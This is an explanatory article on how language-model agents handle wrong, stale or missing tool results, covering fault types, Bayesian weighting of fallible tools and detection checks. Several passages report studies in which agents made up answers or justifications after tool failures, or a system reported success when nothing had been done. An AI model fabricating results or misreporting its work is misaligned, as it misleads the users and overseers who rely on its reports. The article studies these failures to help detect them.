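# Unreliable tool results and environment feedback in language-model agents

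## What tools return and how it goes wrong

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task in steps, calling tools and reading what they return. Its tools might be a search engine, a company database, a program interpreter or a web browser. They provide information that was not in the model's training data, and they let it act, for instance by editing a file or placing an order. A tool result is anything a tool returns to the agent, such as text, data, an error message or a whole web page.

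Tool results are sometimes wrong, out of date or incomplete, and an agent that acts on a bad one can fail even though it reasoned well. The model can also cause a failure itself, by misremembering a fact or misreading a correct result. Both kinds of failure tend to produce a wrong answer in fluent prose, but they need different fixes, because a better model won't correct an outdated database. Most tests of agents have assumed reliable tools, as Yang, Song and colleagues point out in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026). In 2026 several research groups, including theirs, deliberately broke the tools and recorded what the agents did.

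### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. It cannot open a database or run a program, so the software around it, the harness, does that on its behalf. The two work in a loop:

1. The harness sends the model the user's task and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes.
2. The model writes either an answer to the user or a tool call, which is a short structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments.
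3. If the model wrote a call, the harness runs it and collects whatever comes back.
4. The harness adds that result to the conversation as more text and sends the whole conversation to the model again.
5. The model reads the longer conversation and writes the next call, or an answer that ends the loop.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the same cycle in its developer documentation, where each call is a round trip between the model and the application. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

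Suppose a user tells an agent to reorder a part if fewer than 20 are in stock. The model calls the inventory tool, which returns 45, so it places no order and reports that there is plenty. But the 45 came from a cache, a copy of the data kept to reduce load on the main database, and it was last updated yesterday. Overnight orders have since reduced the stock to 12. The part later runs out, even though the model handled the number it received correctly.

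*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the loop in a way that shows where errors enter. It splits the state of the environment into two parts. One is the log of everything the user, the model and the tools have exchanged, which the agent can read in full. The other is the system's database, which the agent sees only partly, through tool calls. The shelf count is in the database, and the agent only ever had the text "45".

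### Model uncertainty and source uncertainty

Lymperopoulos and Sarathy argue in *Tools in the Loop* (2025) that both model uncertainty and source uncertainty affect an agent's final answer. Model uncertainty comes from the model's own knowledge and reasoning, while source uncertainty is doubt about whether a tool result is true, regardless of what the model knows. A method that examines only the model misses the uncertainty from tool results.

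In the stock example, source uncertainty is high and model uncertainty is close to zero, because the model would output that 45 exceeds 20 on every one of a hundred runs. If the tool instead read a live, accurate count but returned "3 packs", source uncertainty would be low. But the model cannot recall whether this manufacturer packs the part in fives or tens, so there could be 15 in stock or 30, and its decision may change from one run to the next.

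Asking the model how sure it is will not reveal that a cached reading is stale. Suppose a tool reports 45 parts on a shelf on two different mornings. On the first, someone counted them a minute ago. On the second, the number comes from yesterday's cache and the shelf holds only 12. The harness passes the model the same text both times, and the model's output depends only on that text and randomness in sampling, so its stated confidence cannot differ systematically between the two mornings. If the model knew that one in ten of this tool's readings was stale, it could say "90%" every time and be right on average, but that would not identify which readings were stale.

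*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) argues that noisy tools and changing environments add uncertainty that no introspection on the model can estimate. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, ran into this problem while building a benchmark of wrong tool results in e-commerce. They classified errors into seven types but tested only six. They left out stale values because an agent needs earlier or dated evidence to recognise one, and their agents had none.

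This argument holds only when nothing in the text distinguishes the two mornings. A timestamp on the result, or an earlier message about a large order last night, gives the model something to reason with. The model's own knowledge also helps when a value is absurd, but 45 is an ordinary stock count. Yang and colleagues doctored search results for factual questions, and the models passed on an unrelated value (the number 11 as the German chancellor) far less often than a plausible one (Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor).

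Tool use may make a model more confident in answers that are still wrong. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with and without tools, and averaged its stated confidence on questions it got wrong in every set-up. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the average rose from 0.879 without tools to 0.948 after training with web search. On competition mathematics from 2024, it fell from 0.968 to 0.868 with a code interpreter. They attribute the difference to search results being noisy, while running code gives exact feedback. Results from one model of this size are weak evidence about current agents.

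Statisticians have long called uncertainty epistemic if it comes from missing knowledge that more data could supply, and aleatoric if it comes from chance or noise in the thing itself, like the next toss of a coin, which more data would not reduce. The forgotten pack size is a fair example of epistemic uncertainty. The stale count fits neither term well. It isn't epistemic uncertainty in the model, because no further training would have taught the model what is on the shelf this morning. It isn't due to chance either, because a second call returns 45 again.

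Lin and colleagues put tools and environments in a separate category of their classification. They treat noise from tools as aleatoric from the agent's position at a given step, but add that the agent can sometimes reduce it by repeating a query or checking another source, which strictly aleatoric uncertainty would not allow. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, think the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is unsuited to interactive agents, because whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what the agent can still ask or look up. They also show that the published definitions conflict. If a learner has narrowed an unknown probability down to either 0 or 1, its epistemic uncertainty is maximal under one definition, because the two candidates disagree completely, but almost zero under another, because only two candidates remain.

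*PlanU* (Deng, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses a third split, between randomness in the model's sampling and randomness in the environment, such as a block-stacking move that fails one time in five. This works for planning, but it doesn't cover a cache that is wrong in the same way on every call, because that error isn't random.

### Kinds of tool fault

A tool fault is a tool result that is missing, wrong, incomplete or out of date even though the agent's call was correct. This excludes errors that agents make in the call itself. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, lists invented function names, wrong argument values, and guesses at values the user never gave. Suppose a tool returns 45, which is the figure for the wrong part. This is a tool fault if the agent sent the right part number and the tool looked up the wrong record, but it is the agent's mistake if the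 agent sent the wrong number. The agent reads "45" in both cases. Attackers also plant some wrong results, but that is a security problem with its own literature, and the faults described below are unintentional.

A tool failure is loud if it warns the agent with an error message or a timeout, and quiet if it looks like a normal result but has the wrong content. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) created quiet failures by changing a number by 20 to 60 percent, dropping an item from a list or replacing a field. Agents noticed these much less often than loud ones. Other researchers call the two kinds explicit and implicit, or refer to quiet failures as silent errors.

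Loud failures usually have their own channel. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* documents an `is_error` flag that the application can set on a result. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers six common loud failures: a timeout, a rate limit, a refused login, a server error, malformed data, and a message that a parameter is no longer valid.

How long the fault lasts matters as well, because it decides whether trying again can work. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, cross this distinction with the previous one. In their benchmark a passing fault hits only the first call, and a lasting one hits every call to the same tool. The inventory tool could fail in all four ways:

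| | Passing | Lasting |
|---|---|---|
| Loud | The service times out once and works on the second call | The service has moved, and every call returns "404 not found" |
| Quiet | One reading catches the database in the middle of an update and gives 45; the next gives 12 | The tool reads the wrong warehouse's records on every call |

Whether a fault is lasting depends on the job. If a cache refreshes every night, yesterday's data is a lasting fault for an agent that finishes in a minute, but a temporary one for an agent that checks daily. Benchmarks can obscure the difference between lasting and temporary faults. Zhou and colleagues make all six of their errors disappear after the first call, so a simple retry with the correct tool earns full marks. In practice, calls that use a revoked password or an old parameter name keep failing until someone changes something. Tian, Shi and colleagues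 (2026) note in *Beyond Function Calling* that an agent cannot directly tell whether an error is temporary or whether a field is stale.

The remaining question is what is wrong with the result. Six defects cover most cases.

- Missing. The inventory service never responds. Zhou and colleagues cite a real case in LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, whose default settings put no time limit on a request, so a slow tool could leave the agent waiting forever.
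- Wrong. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a tool that labels a user's interests. The user watches local football videos, one of which mentions blockchain-based fan tokens. After an update the tool returns "blockchain" where it used to return "local sports".
- Partial. A search for suppliers returns the first page of matches with no sign that there are more. In the experiments of *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), incomplete data led agents to make up an answer in as many as 38% of runs, while flat refusals mostly led them to admit failure.
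- Stale. The cached 45 is one case. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes another, in which an agent changes a record, reads it back to check, and gets the old version because the copy it reads has not caught up.
- About the wrong thing. The tool returns a correct, current count for a part with a nearly identical name.
- Success reported with nothing done. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, a study of one personal-assistant system in daily use, mentions 67 automatic checks that had silently run empty strings for months.

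A tool call can also appear to fail when the action has succeeded. *Verified Tool Calls* includes the case where a server carries out an action but the connection times out before the confirmation arrives. If this had happened to the stock agent's order, the agent would have seen an error, tried again and bought the parts twice.

Different tools tend to produce different defects. Search results mix pages of different ages, and some search tools also summarise them, so an error can come from a page or from the summary. APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data from one another, change while agents depend on them. Tian and colleagues model renamed fields, changed units and documentation that no longer matches the service. A web page can load normally but contain only a cookie notice, because the real content appears after a script has run.

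Code execution differs from the other tools because an interpreter seldom miscalculates. Yang and colleagues had to alter its printed numbers to get wrong output from correct programs. When ordinary code output is wrong, the more likely cause is a bug in the program, and since the model usually wrote the program, the error is the agent's own. Tool faults in code execution include a missing library, output that the harness truncated, and an outdated copy of a data file.

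Quiet faults do more damage downstream than explicit errors because they return a false value that the agent can use. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a benchmark of long tool-use tasks, agents never passed explicit error messages into later calls, although some kept looking for follow-up tools as if the failed call had worked. After a quiet failure, they used the false value as evidence in later calls.

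A fault can also start loud and turn quiet before it reaches the model. In the system that Wu studied, a logging bug saved an HTTP 400 error page, which a web server sends when it rejects a request, into a cache where the next job expected news items. The model treated the error text as source material and wrote an industry analysis about a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site that hosts AI models). The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest. The server had reported the error properly, but the harness lost the warning. Whether a failure is loud therefore depends on everything between the tool and the model as well as on the tool.

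## How far one tool result should change a belief

A quiet failure looks like a normal result, so an agent has to decide how much to believe a result without knowing whether the tool worked. Courts have the same problem with witnesses who are usually right. In both cases, how much the evidence should count depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand, how often the source is right, and what the source tends to report when it is wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, combines these three factors.

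### Bayes' rule for a fallible tool

A user asks who holds a certain office. Before searching, the model gives A 90%, B 2% and all other candidates together 8%. The search tool then returns B. The calculation needs three quantities:

- The prior, P(B), is the model's probability for B before it reads the result. Here it is 0.02.
- The tool's accuracy, r, is the probability that the tool returns the true answer. Here it is 0.95.
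- The error distribution gives the probability of each particular mistake. Only one entry matters here: e, the probability that the tool returns B when someone else holds the office. (For simplicity, e is the same whoever that is.) All the tool's mistakes together add up to 5%, so e cannot be more than 0.05, and it is usually much less.

Bayes' rule then gives the new probability of B:

P(B, given that the tool returned B) = r × P(B) / [r × P(B) + e × (1 − P(B))]

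The numerator is the probability that B is true and the tool reports it. The denominator adds the probability that B is false and the tool reports it anyway. The table gives the result for two values of e. When e is 0.005, B is one of many mistakes the tool might make. When e is 0.04, B is the tool's typical mistake, for instance because B held the office until recently and many old pages still name B.

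| Who holds the office | Prior | Prior × probability of returning B, if e = 0.005 | New belief | Prior × probability of returning B, if e = 0.04 | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.02 | 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.0190 | 79.5% | 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.0190 | 32.6% |
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 × 0.005 = 0.0045 | 18.8% | 0.90 × 0.04 = 0.0360 | 61.9% |
| Anyone else | 0.08 | 0.08 × 0.005 = 0.0004 | 1.7% | 0.08 × 0.04 = 0.0032 | 5.5% |
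| Total | 1.00 | 0.0239 | 100% | 0.0582 | 100% |

If B is a rare mistake for the tool, the probability of B rises to about 80% and that of A falls to about 19%. If B is the tool's typical mistake, A stays ahead at about 62% to 33%. The tool is right 95% of the time in both cases, so the kind of error it makes matters as much as how often it errs.

In odds, the model starts at 45 to 1 for A over B. The result multiplies the odds of B by the likelihood ratio, r/e. This ratio is 190 if B is a rare mistake, more than enough to make B likelier than A, but only about 24 if B is the typical mistake. After the result, A and B are equally likely when e is 0.021, or about one call in 47.

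The number of possible answers also matters, because having more options lets a source's errors be divided among more wrong answers. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) gives the ratio as 3r/(1 − r) for four-choice questions where every wrong option is equally likely. This is 57 for a source that is right 95% of the time and 1 for a source that is right 25% of the time, since that source is guessing. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so the ratio is r/(1 − r), or 19 for the source that is right 95% of the time. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) derives the same expression as an upper limit on how strongly a report can count as evidence when there are two possibilities. If a model is 98% sure that the answer is no and a tool that is right 95% of the time returns yes, the probability of yes rises only to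 28%.

Guo and colleagues found that two small models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, don't follow this rule. They told each model that a predictor of a stated accuracy favoured one of the four options. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should multiply the odds of that option by about 360, but the average shift corresponded to a factor of about 4 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. Both models also moved towards the predictor's choice even when its stated accuracy was zero.

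Larger models that reason before answering do much better when given the numbers. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented protein classes and lab tests, then gave models the prior and the exact probabilities of each test result. The models were far off without reasoning, but recent open models came close to the exact answer when they reasoned, and their remaining errors were mostly in arithmetic. When the problem needed a simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up the output until it was given a Python interpreter, after which it closely matched the correct answer. An agent with a code tool can therefore do the calculation, though getting the right inputs is harder.

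### What a surprising result implies about the tool

The same calculation gives the probability that the tool made a mistake, which is one minus the updated probability that B holds the office. Before the call, the probability of a mistake was 5%. After the tool returns B, it is about 20% if B is a rare mistake and 67% if B is the typical one. If the tool had returned A, the more likely answer before the call, the probability of a mistake would have fallen to 0.5% or less.

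Belief in the claim and trust in the source can therefore move in opposite directions. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) gives the example of someone who tells you that the Earth is flat. You should then think the claim very slightly more likely and the speaker less reliable. In the A/B example with the typical mistake, the probability of B rises from 2% to 33%, while the probability of a fault rises from 5% to 67%.

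The agent should not then lower r and rerun the calculation on the same result. The 33% already allows for the chance of a fault, so a second discount would count the surprise twice. The agent should use the lower r for the tool's next results.

Agreement with a model's current beliefs is a limited test of a tool's reliability. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2021), in *Formal models of source reliability*, simulated agents that received ten reports from one source about a single claim. Some agents revised their trust after each report by how well it fitted their current belief, while others kept their trust fixed at about two thirds. When the agents started with no opinion on the claim, revising trust made them barely more accurate. None of them recognised a source that was systematically wrong, because an agent that starts with mild trust comes to believe the false reports, and each new one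 then seems to confirm that the source is reliable. A tool that reads the wrong warehouse's records on every call would have the same effect on an agent that knew nothing about the stock. To estimate a tool's reliability, the agent needs some results that it has checked in another way.

### Estimating reliability from checked results

When some of a tool's past results have been checked, the usual estimate of its accuracy is a beta distribution, which shows how plausible each accuracy between 0 and 1 is. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) start by treating every accuracy as equally plausible. After c correct and w wrong results, the distribution is Beta(c + 1, w + 1), with mean (c + 1)/(c + w + 2).

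Under a uniform prior, a tool with 94 correct results and 4 wrong ones has a mean estimated accuracy of 95/100, or 95%. A newer tool with 18 correct results and none wrong has a mean of 19/20, also 95%. A single result from either tool deserves the same weight, because only the mean enters Bayes' rule. But the agent knows much less about the new tool. There is a 95% chance that the old tool's accuracy is above 91%, and the same chance that the new tool's is above 85%. One more mistake would lower the old tool's estimate to 94.1% and the new tool's to 90.5%.

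A prompt that describes a tool as "95% reliable" omits this difference, and models have trouble accounting for it even when they have the full record. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed nine open models a series of coin tosses, then added new tosses to see how firmly each model held its estimate. For a perfect reasoner, 64 old tosses would weigh as much as 64 new ones. They weighed as much as 20 to 53 new tosses when the models saw the tosses one by one, and 9 to 151 when they saw only the totals. The largest models did no better than the smallest. When the models first reasoned and wrote out the counts, the range was 58 to 67 in both formats, but the models also followed a written count when it was wrong. It is therefore safer for the harness to store the counts and calculate the estimate than to leave a summary in the conversation for the model to interpret.

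The checked results also have to be a fair sample. An agent that checks only surprising results will underestimate the tool's reliability, since those are the results most likely to be wrong.

Reliability also has to be recorded separately for each type of query. Suppose 900 of 1,000 checked searches were about settled facts and 100 were about current office-holders, and the tool got 891 of the first group right but only 59 of the second. Its overall accuracy is 95%, but the relevant figure for the A/B question is its 59% accuracy on office-holders, so r is 0.59. If four fifths of its mistakes about office-holders name the predecessor, e is 0.41 × 0.8, or about 0.33. A result naming the predecessor then raises the probability of B only from 2% to 3.5%.

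Narrower categories leave fewer checks in each. With 6 correct and 4 wrong results on a new type of query, the formula gives 58%, but ten checks are too few for a precise estimate. A common compromise is to start from the tool's overall record and count it as a few observations. If the overall 95% counts as ten earlier results, the estimate becomes 78%, and further checks gradually outweigh the starting point.

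The beta distribution uses only the counts of right and wrong results, so tracking which wrong answers the tool gave requires a separate tally. Because mistakes are scarce, that tally gives only a rough estimate. If three of a tool's four recorded mistakes named a former office-holder, the true share of its mistakes that do so could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to over 90%.

There is some evidence that combining the results of several checks on generated code with a Bayesian model helps to spot wrong programs. In *Bayesian control for coding agents* (2026), a method that did this was better at spotting them than the next best method by 6.5% on average. On coding problems of medium difficulty, though, using the plain success rate of the tools worked best.

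### Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence

In the A/B example, the agent knew exactly what the tool had returned and doubted only whether it was true. Sometimes the evidence itself is unclear. In a 1965 example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight and is then 70% sure that it is green. The observation gives them new probabilities for the colours, but no definite statement to put into Bayes' rule.

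Jeffrey's rule extends such a change to other beliefs. It multiplies the probability of a conclusion under each possibility by that possibility's new probability, then adds the products. Suppose the user in the A/B example wants to know whether the office-holder will sign a bill, and the model's probability for this is 70% if B holds the office, 30% if A does and 50% for anyone else. With the beliefs from the rare-mistake calculation, the answer is 0.795 × 0.7 + 0.188 × 0.3 + 0.017 × 0.5, or 62%. If B is the typical mistake, the answer is 44%. An agent that accepted the tool's result as certain would get 70%.

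Diaconis and Zabell (1982), in *Updating Subjective Probability*, state that the rule applies only if the new evidence changes how likely each possibility is, but not how likely other claims are given each possibility. If the page that names B also reports that the bill is in trouble, the 70% and 30% are out of date and the rule no longer applies.

Jeffrey's rule needs the probabilities of A and B given all the evidence, including the tool result. It is easy to use the tool's 95% accuracy as the new probability of B, but accuracy is the probability of a correct result given the truth. This mistake would put B at 95% and A at 4.6%, regardless of which errors the tool tends to make or how unlikely B was before. The witness model supplies the right probabilities by applying Bayes' rule to the tool result. Jeffrey's rule then uses them to update the belief about the bill.

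In *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, Jacobs (2018) shows how much the choice of method can matter. A disease affects 1% of people, and a test for it is positive in 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. Someone reads a test in the dark and is 80% certain that it is positive. Jeffrey's rule takes 80% as the final probability of a positive test, which gives a 12% probability of disease. Judea Pearl's method, virtual evidence, treats the 80% as evidence favouring a positive test by 4 to 1 and combines this with the 6% prior probability of a positive test, which gives a 3% probability of disease. The witness model is a form of virtual evidence, because r and e describe how strongly the result favours each answer.

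Some tools attach a confidence to their results, and the agent has to know what the number means. Munk, Mead and Wood (2022), in *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators*, discuss a ball whose fall is timed at "0.5 seconds, plus or minus 0.05". This could describe where the true time lies, or how much the stopwatch varies around it. A tool result such as "B, confidence 95%" is ambiguous in the same way. The paper recommends Jeffrey's rule for a statement about the quantity itself and virtual evidence for a statement about how well each value explains the observation.

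The methods also differ when results arrive one after another. As Jacobs notes, virtual evidence gives the same answer in any order, but Jeffrey's rule does not. Under Jeffrey's rule, if one report sets B to 95% and the next sets A to 95%, the agent ends up believing A. If the reports arrive in the opposite order, it ends up believing B.

### Weak points

The calculation depends heavily on the prior, especially its small probabilities. In the typical-mistake case, A is more likely than B, at 62% to 33%, because B started at 2%. If B had started at about 4%, the two would be equally likely. With a less confident prior of 70% for A, 10% for B and 20% for the rest, B would be more likely, at 73% to 21%. Few models can reliably tell 2% from 4%. Oh and colleagues tested whether two models' stated confidence predicted success on customer-service tasks. A randomly chosen success had higher confidence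 than a randomly chosen failure 52% to 69% of the time, where 50% is chance.

Asking for all the probabilities together helps keep them consistent. Filbry and colleagues found that when models gave probabilities for related events in separate chats, the numbers contradicted one another in more than half of the scenarios for nearly every model and type of contradiction they tested. Within one conversation, contradictions fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Consistent numbers can still be wrong. The agent should also state its prior before it reads the result, because the result may influence a prior stated afterwards. For facts that change, an older prior should carry less weight.

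Error rates are a bigger gap, because hardly any tool comes with a measured r, let alone an e for each wrong answer. A model can easily invent plausible figures that make the result look more rigorous than it is. *AlphaBet* (2026) instructs its forecasting agent not to "fabricate data or likelihood ratios to make an update look Bayesian". Without measured rates, an agent can still use the break-even point. In the A/B example, it only has to judge whether the tool would wrongly return B more or less often than once in 47 calls, and for a recent office-holder "more often" is a reasonable guess. The agent can also work with a range. If e could be anywhere between 0.005 and 0.04, the probability of B is between 33% and 80%, so the agent can't tell which answer is more likely. Oh and colleagues mention imprecise probability, the theory of such ranges, as one possible way to handle unreliable tool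 results.

The witness model also assumes that mistakes are independent, but real tools tend to fail in clusters. Suppose a tool is in an outage 5% of the time, and it gives wrong results on 81% of calls during an outage and 1% otherwise. Its overall error rate is still 5%. But once the agent has confirmed one mistake, the probability of an outage is 81%, and the next result from the same period has a 66% chance of being wrong. The beta estimate from 98 checks would be 6%. Even before the agent confirms a mistake, a surprising result raises the chance that the next one is wrong, from 5% to about 45% if this tool returns B and B is its typical mistake.

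Clustered mistakes also limit what an agent can learn by repeating a call. If mistakes were independent, a second B from the same tool would raise the probability of B from 33% to 92% in the typical-mistake case. If the tool reads the same outdated page both times, the second result adds no information and the probability stays at 33%. A different source helps only to the extent that it does not share the fault.

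## Detecting a failed or wrong tool result

Consulting a second source requires at least one more call, so an agent can first look for signs of failure in the result itself and in what it has already seen. The table lists seven checks for the inventory tool that returned a cached count of 45 when the shelf held 12, ordered roughly from least to most effort.

| Check | A fault it catches | A fault it misses |
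|---|---|---|
| 1. Error status | The service times out or returns "404 not found" | An error page that arrives marked as a success |
| 2. Empty or truncated output | A blank reply, or a supplier list with 20 of 63 matches | A shortened list that gives no total |
| 3. Format | A web page where a number should be, or no "quantity" field | Any wrong whole number |
| 4. Possible range | −3 parts, or 45,000 on a shelf with room for 200 | The cached 45 |
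| 5. Match with the request | A count for part 210 when the agent asked about part 201, a count in packs, or yesterday's date | The cached 45, if the result has no date |
| 6. Agreement with earlier results | The cached 45, if the agent has already seen that 33 parts shipped overnight | The cached 45, if the agent has seen nothing else about the stock |
| 7. Second reading after a write | "Order accepted", with no order in the system | A wrong count that led the agent to order, or not to |

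The cached value of 45 passes the first four checks. It fails the fifth only if the result has a date, and the sixth only if the agent knows about the overnight orders. How old a result can be before it fails the fifth check depends on how fast the stock changes.

The first four checks need only the result, so the harness can run them in ordinary code on every call. The fifth also needs the request, the sixth needs the earlier conversation, and the seventh requires another tool call.

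### Running the checks

An error status shows that a call failed but often not why. In the system that Wu studied, an evening digest failed two days running with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". It failed because a backup model provider's free quota had run out. The provider's reply included this reason, but three programs in a row each dropped part of the reply.

The harness can also check whether the tool ran at all. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, Ye and Lin (2026) tested agents that read values from the datasheets of electronic components. A formatting setting stopped one model from writing tool calls, so it answered without opening the datasheet and made up the source text. Its values were correct, so a test that scored only the values would have passed it, but the log showed no tool calls. Ye and Lin's detector, which checks only what tools an agent called, raised no false alarms on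 207 sound extractions. They did not measure how well it works when an agent calls the right tools and still answers wrongly.

Empty output is ambiguous. If the inventory tool returns an empty list of open orders, nobody may have ordered the part, or the agent's login may not have access to orders. Wu describes a backup job that failed for 60 days because the operating system was blocking it. The same restriction blocked the commands Wu used to investigate, so they returned nothing, and the system recorded this as normal. Wu fixed this by saving error messages separately from output and labeling blocked commands as blocked.

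Models can usually recognise an unusable result if they have to classify it. Sethi and Kenzhebayev (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave models tool results that could not answer the question. In 14.10% of responses, the model stated an unsupported value or gave a made-up reason for declining. The rate fell to 0.87% when the model first had to write whether the retrieval had succeeded.

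Truncated output is harder to spot because the part that remains is correct. One agent in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* received only half of a table, added it up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. When the study varied only the content of the faulty result, and not the tool or the moment of failure, agents gave a confident wrong answer in 35% of runs with partial data, about 20% with an empty result and 16% with a refusal.

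Checking the final answer against the tool results does not solve this. In the same study, code compared the answer's figures with the tool results and recomputed its totals. When the data was truncated, wrong answers were about as common with this code (40.7%) as without it (38.3%), because the sums were correct for the rows the agent had. A useful check needs information from outside those rows, such as a stated total, a link to the next page or a separate query for the number of records. Sometimes no such information is available. In *ToolRobustBench* (2026), a benchmark of faults in tool use, missing evidence was the hardest type of fault, and at least one model solved only 49 of 144 such cases. Almost none of those 49 were in the group with the most evidence removed.

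Software can learn many of the format, range and matching rules that someone would otherwise have to write. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) recorded 400 normal runs of tool-use tasks and searched them for patterns that always held. Some rules required a number to be positive or a status to be one of a few known words. Others required the result to repeat an identifier from the request, one field to be a fixed function of another, or one date never to come before another. The search took under two seconds and produced 15,041 rules. On difficult tasks from a benchmark, the rules flagged 79.6% of quiet faults and 1.39% of correct results. An earlier version that checked only the format flagged 55% of faults and 18% of correct results.

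Those figures may be too high, because the benchmark's faults could have closely matched what the rules check for. Panthi and Abdelfattah therefore had an author who had not seen the kinds of rule the detector used write new faults from Wu's list of real failures. Detection fell to about 46%. The rules caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values but only 6 of 27 in plausible text. They would also accept the cached 45, because it is positive and has the right part number.

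Some tools copy the part number from the request into the reply instead of reading it from the record they found, so the numbers always match, even if the tool looked up the wrong part. The harness can test for this by comparing another field, such as the part's description.

When a result disagrees with an earlier one, either could be wrong, or the world may have changed. If a stock count jumps from 12 to 45, the 45 might come from an old cache, or a delivery might have arrived this morning. Comparing quantities that must add up helps. If yesterday's count was 45 and 33 items have shipped since, today's count should be 12 plus any deliveries.

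After a write, the agent should read back what it meant to change. Wu describes a nine-hour outage in which a restart script reported success without checking that the service was running. In another case, a program for installing scheduled jobs ignored an error and reported success, partly because it compared job counts too loosely, and the new job never ran. For the stock agent, looking up its own order by number is safer than checking that the list of orders hasn't shrunk. If the order is missing, the lookup may have returned stale data.

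All of these checks depend on a person or an earlier run having shown what a fault looks like. Wu's system had 4,286 automatic tests and 827 further checks. Wu examined 15 of its silent failures and found that the further checks would have fully prevented none of them. In 12, the cause was of a kind that no check covered. A person reading the system's output found about 70% of the silent failures. This comparison understates how well the tests worked, because any failure they caught didn't count as silent, but the human share is still high.

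### How often agents notice without help

Code is worst at detecting errors in free text, where much depends on whether the model notices a problem while reading. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), an early study of whether models notice, gave five models a broken calculator. For 300 problems such as 9 × (20 + 7), it returned a wrong answer, with one digit changed, digits added or removed, or the sign reversed. The models tended to copy the wrong answer and invent a justification. Without a warning or step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 got 23% of the problems right and GPT-4 got 76%. Some models did much worse with the broken calculator than with no calculator.

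The models did better when they only had to accept or reject an output. With equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 were correct 92% of the time and the smaller Command-R 62%. Rejection depended more on how many characters differed from the right answer than on the numerical size of the error. Models rejected far fewer errors when the right answer was above a million. They also found errors more easily in problems they could solve, although the larger models rejected most wrong outputs even for problems they could not.

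A model that judges one output on request knows that the output might be wrong. Agents at work usually get no such hint. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, repeated the calculator test during ordinary tasks. Each call had a 15% chance of returning a wrong value, and the prompt did not mention this. Five models did both school arithmetic and chemistry problems. The authors counted the faults where they could tell which value the model went on to use:

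| Tool and task | Model used the wrong value |
|---|---|
| Calculator, school arithmetic | 184 of 1,702 (10.8%) |
| Calculator, chemistry | 164 of 260 (63.1%) |
| Looked-up values, chemistry | 681 of 702 (97.0%) |

The models seem to catch a wrong calculation mainly when they can do it without a tool. On school arithmetic, three of the five models re-ran 41% to 70% of the faulty calculations. In chemistry, with values such as −46.2465, none of the five re-ran any. The two tasks also used different kinds of numerical error, so the exact gap is uncertain. A stock count is like the looked-up values because the model cannot work it out.

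Kraishan compared loud and quiet failures within the same tasks, in 1,920 trials. Six models worked through 24 tasks of several steps in simulated environments, including a file system, a trading account and a travel-booking service. The models formed three pairs, from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. One model in each pair was a reasoning variant, which deliberates before it answers. A fifth of the trials had no injected fault. In each of the others, Kraishan set up one of four faults:

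- The call timed out.
- The tool was no longer available.
- The tool rejected a parameter name, as if someone had renamed it.
- The call succeeded but returned a plausible wrong value.

The first three faults are loud and the last is quiet. Each fault affected one call, and later calls worked normally. A separate model then read the call, the result and what the agent wrote next, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The judging model was not told which trials had a fault.

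Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of loud failures and 58.8% of quiet ones. They also did so in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault. The rates for the three loud faults were within a point of one another, although each fault needs a different response. This suggests that agents react mainly to the error message and less to whether the content makes sense. The figure for quiet failures is imprecise (95% confidence interval 46% to 71%) because the wrong value was much easier to spot in some tasks than in others.

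Reasoning variants noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both groups completed the task about equally often. The gap in noticing was largest for Qwen, at 16.6 points, and too small to be reliable for DeepSeek.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* found that removing the agents' written reasoning raised the share of confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 25.6%, and from 38% to 52% when the data was truncated. This finding and Kraishan's seem opposed but can both be true, because that study compared the same agents with and without any written reasoning, whereas Kraishan compared reasoning variants with ordinary models that could still write out their thoughts. Kraishan's judge also counted an agent as having missed a problem if it noticed the problem but didn't mention it. Some reasoning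 is probably better than none, but Kraishan's results give no reason to expect the reasoning variant of a model to notice more problems.

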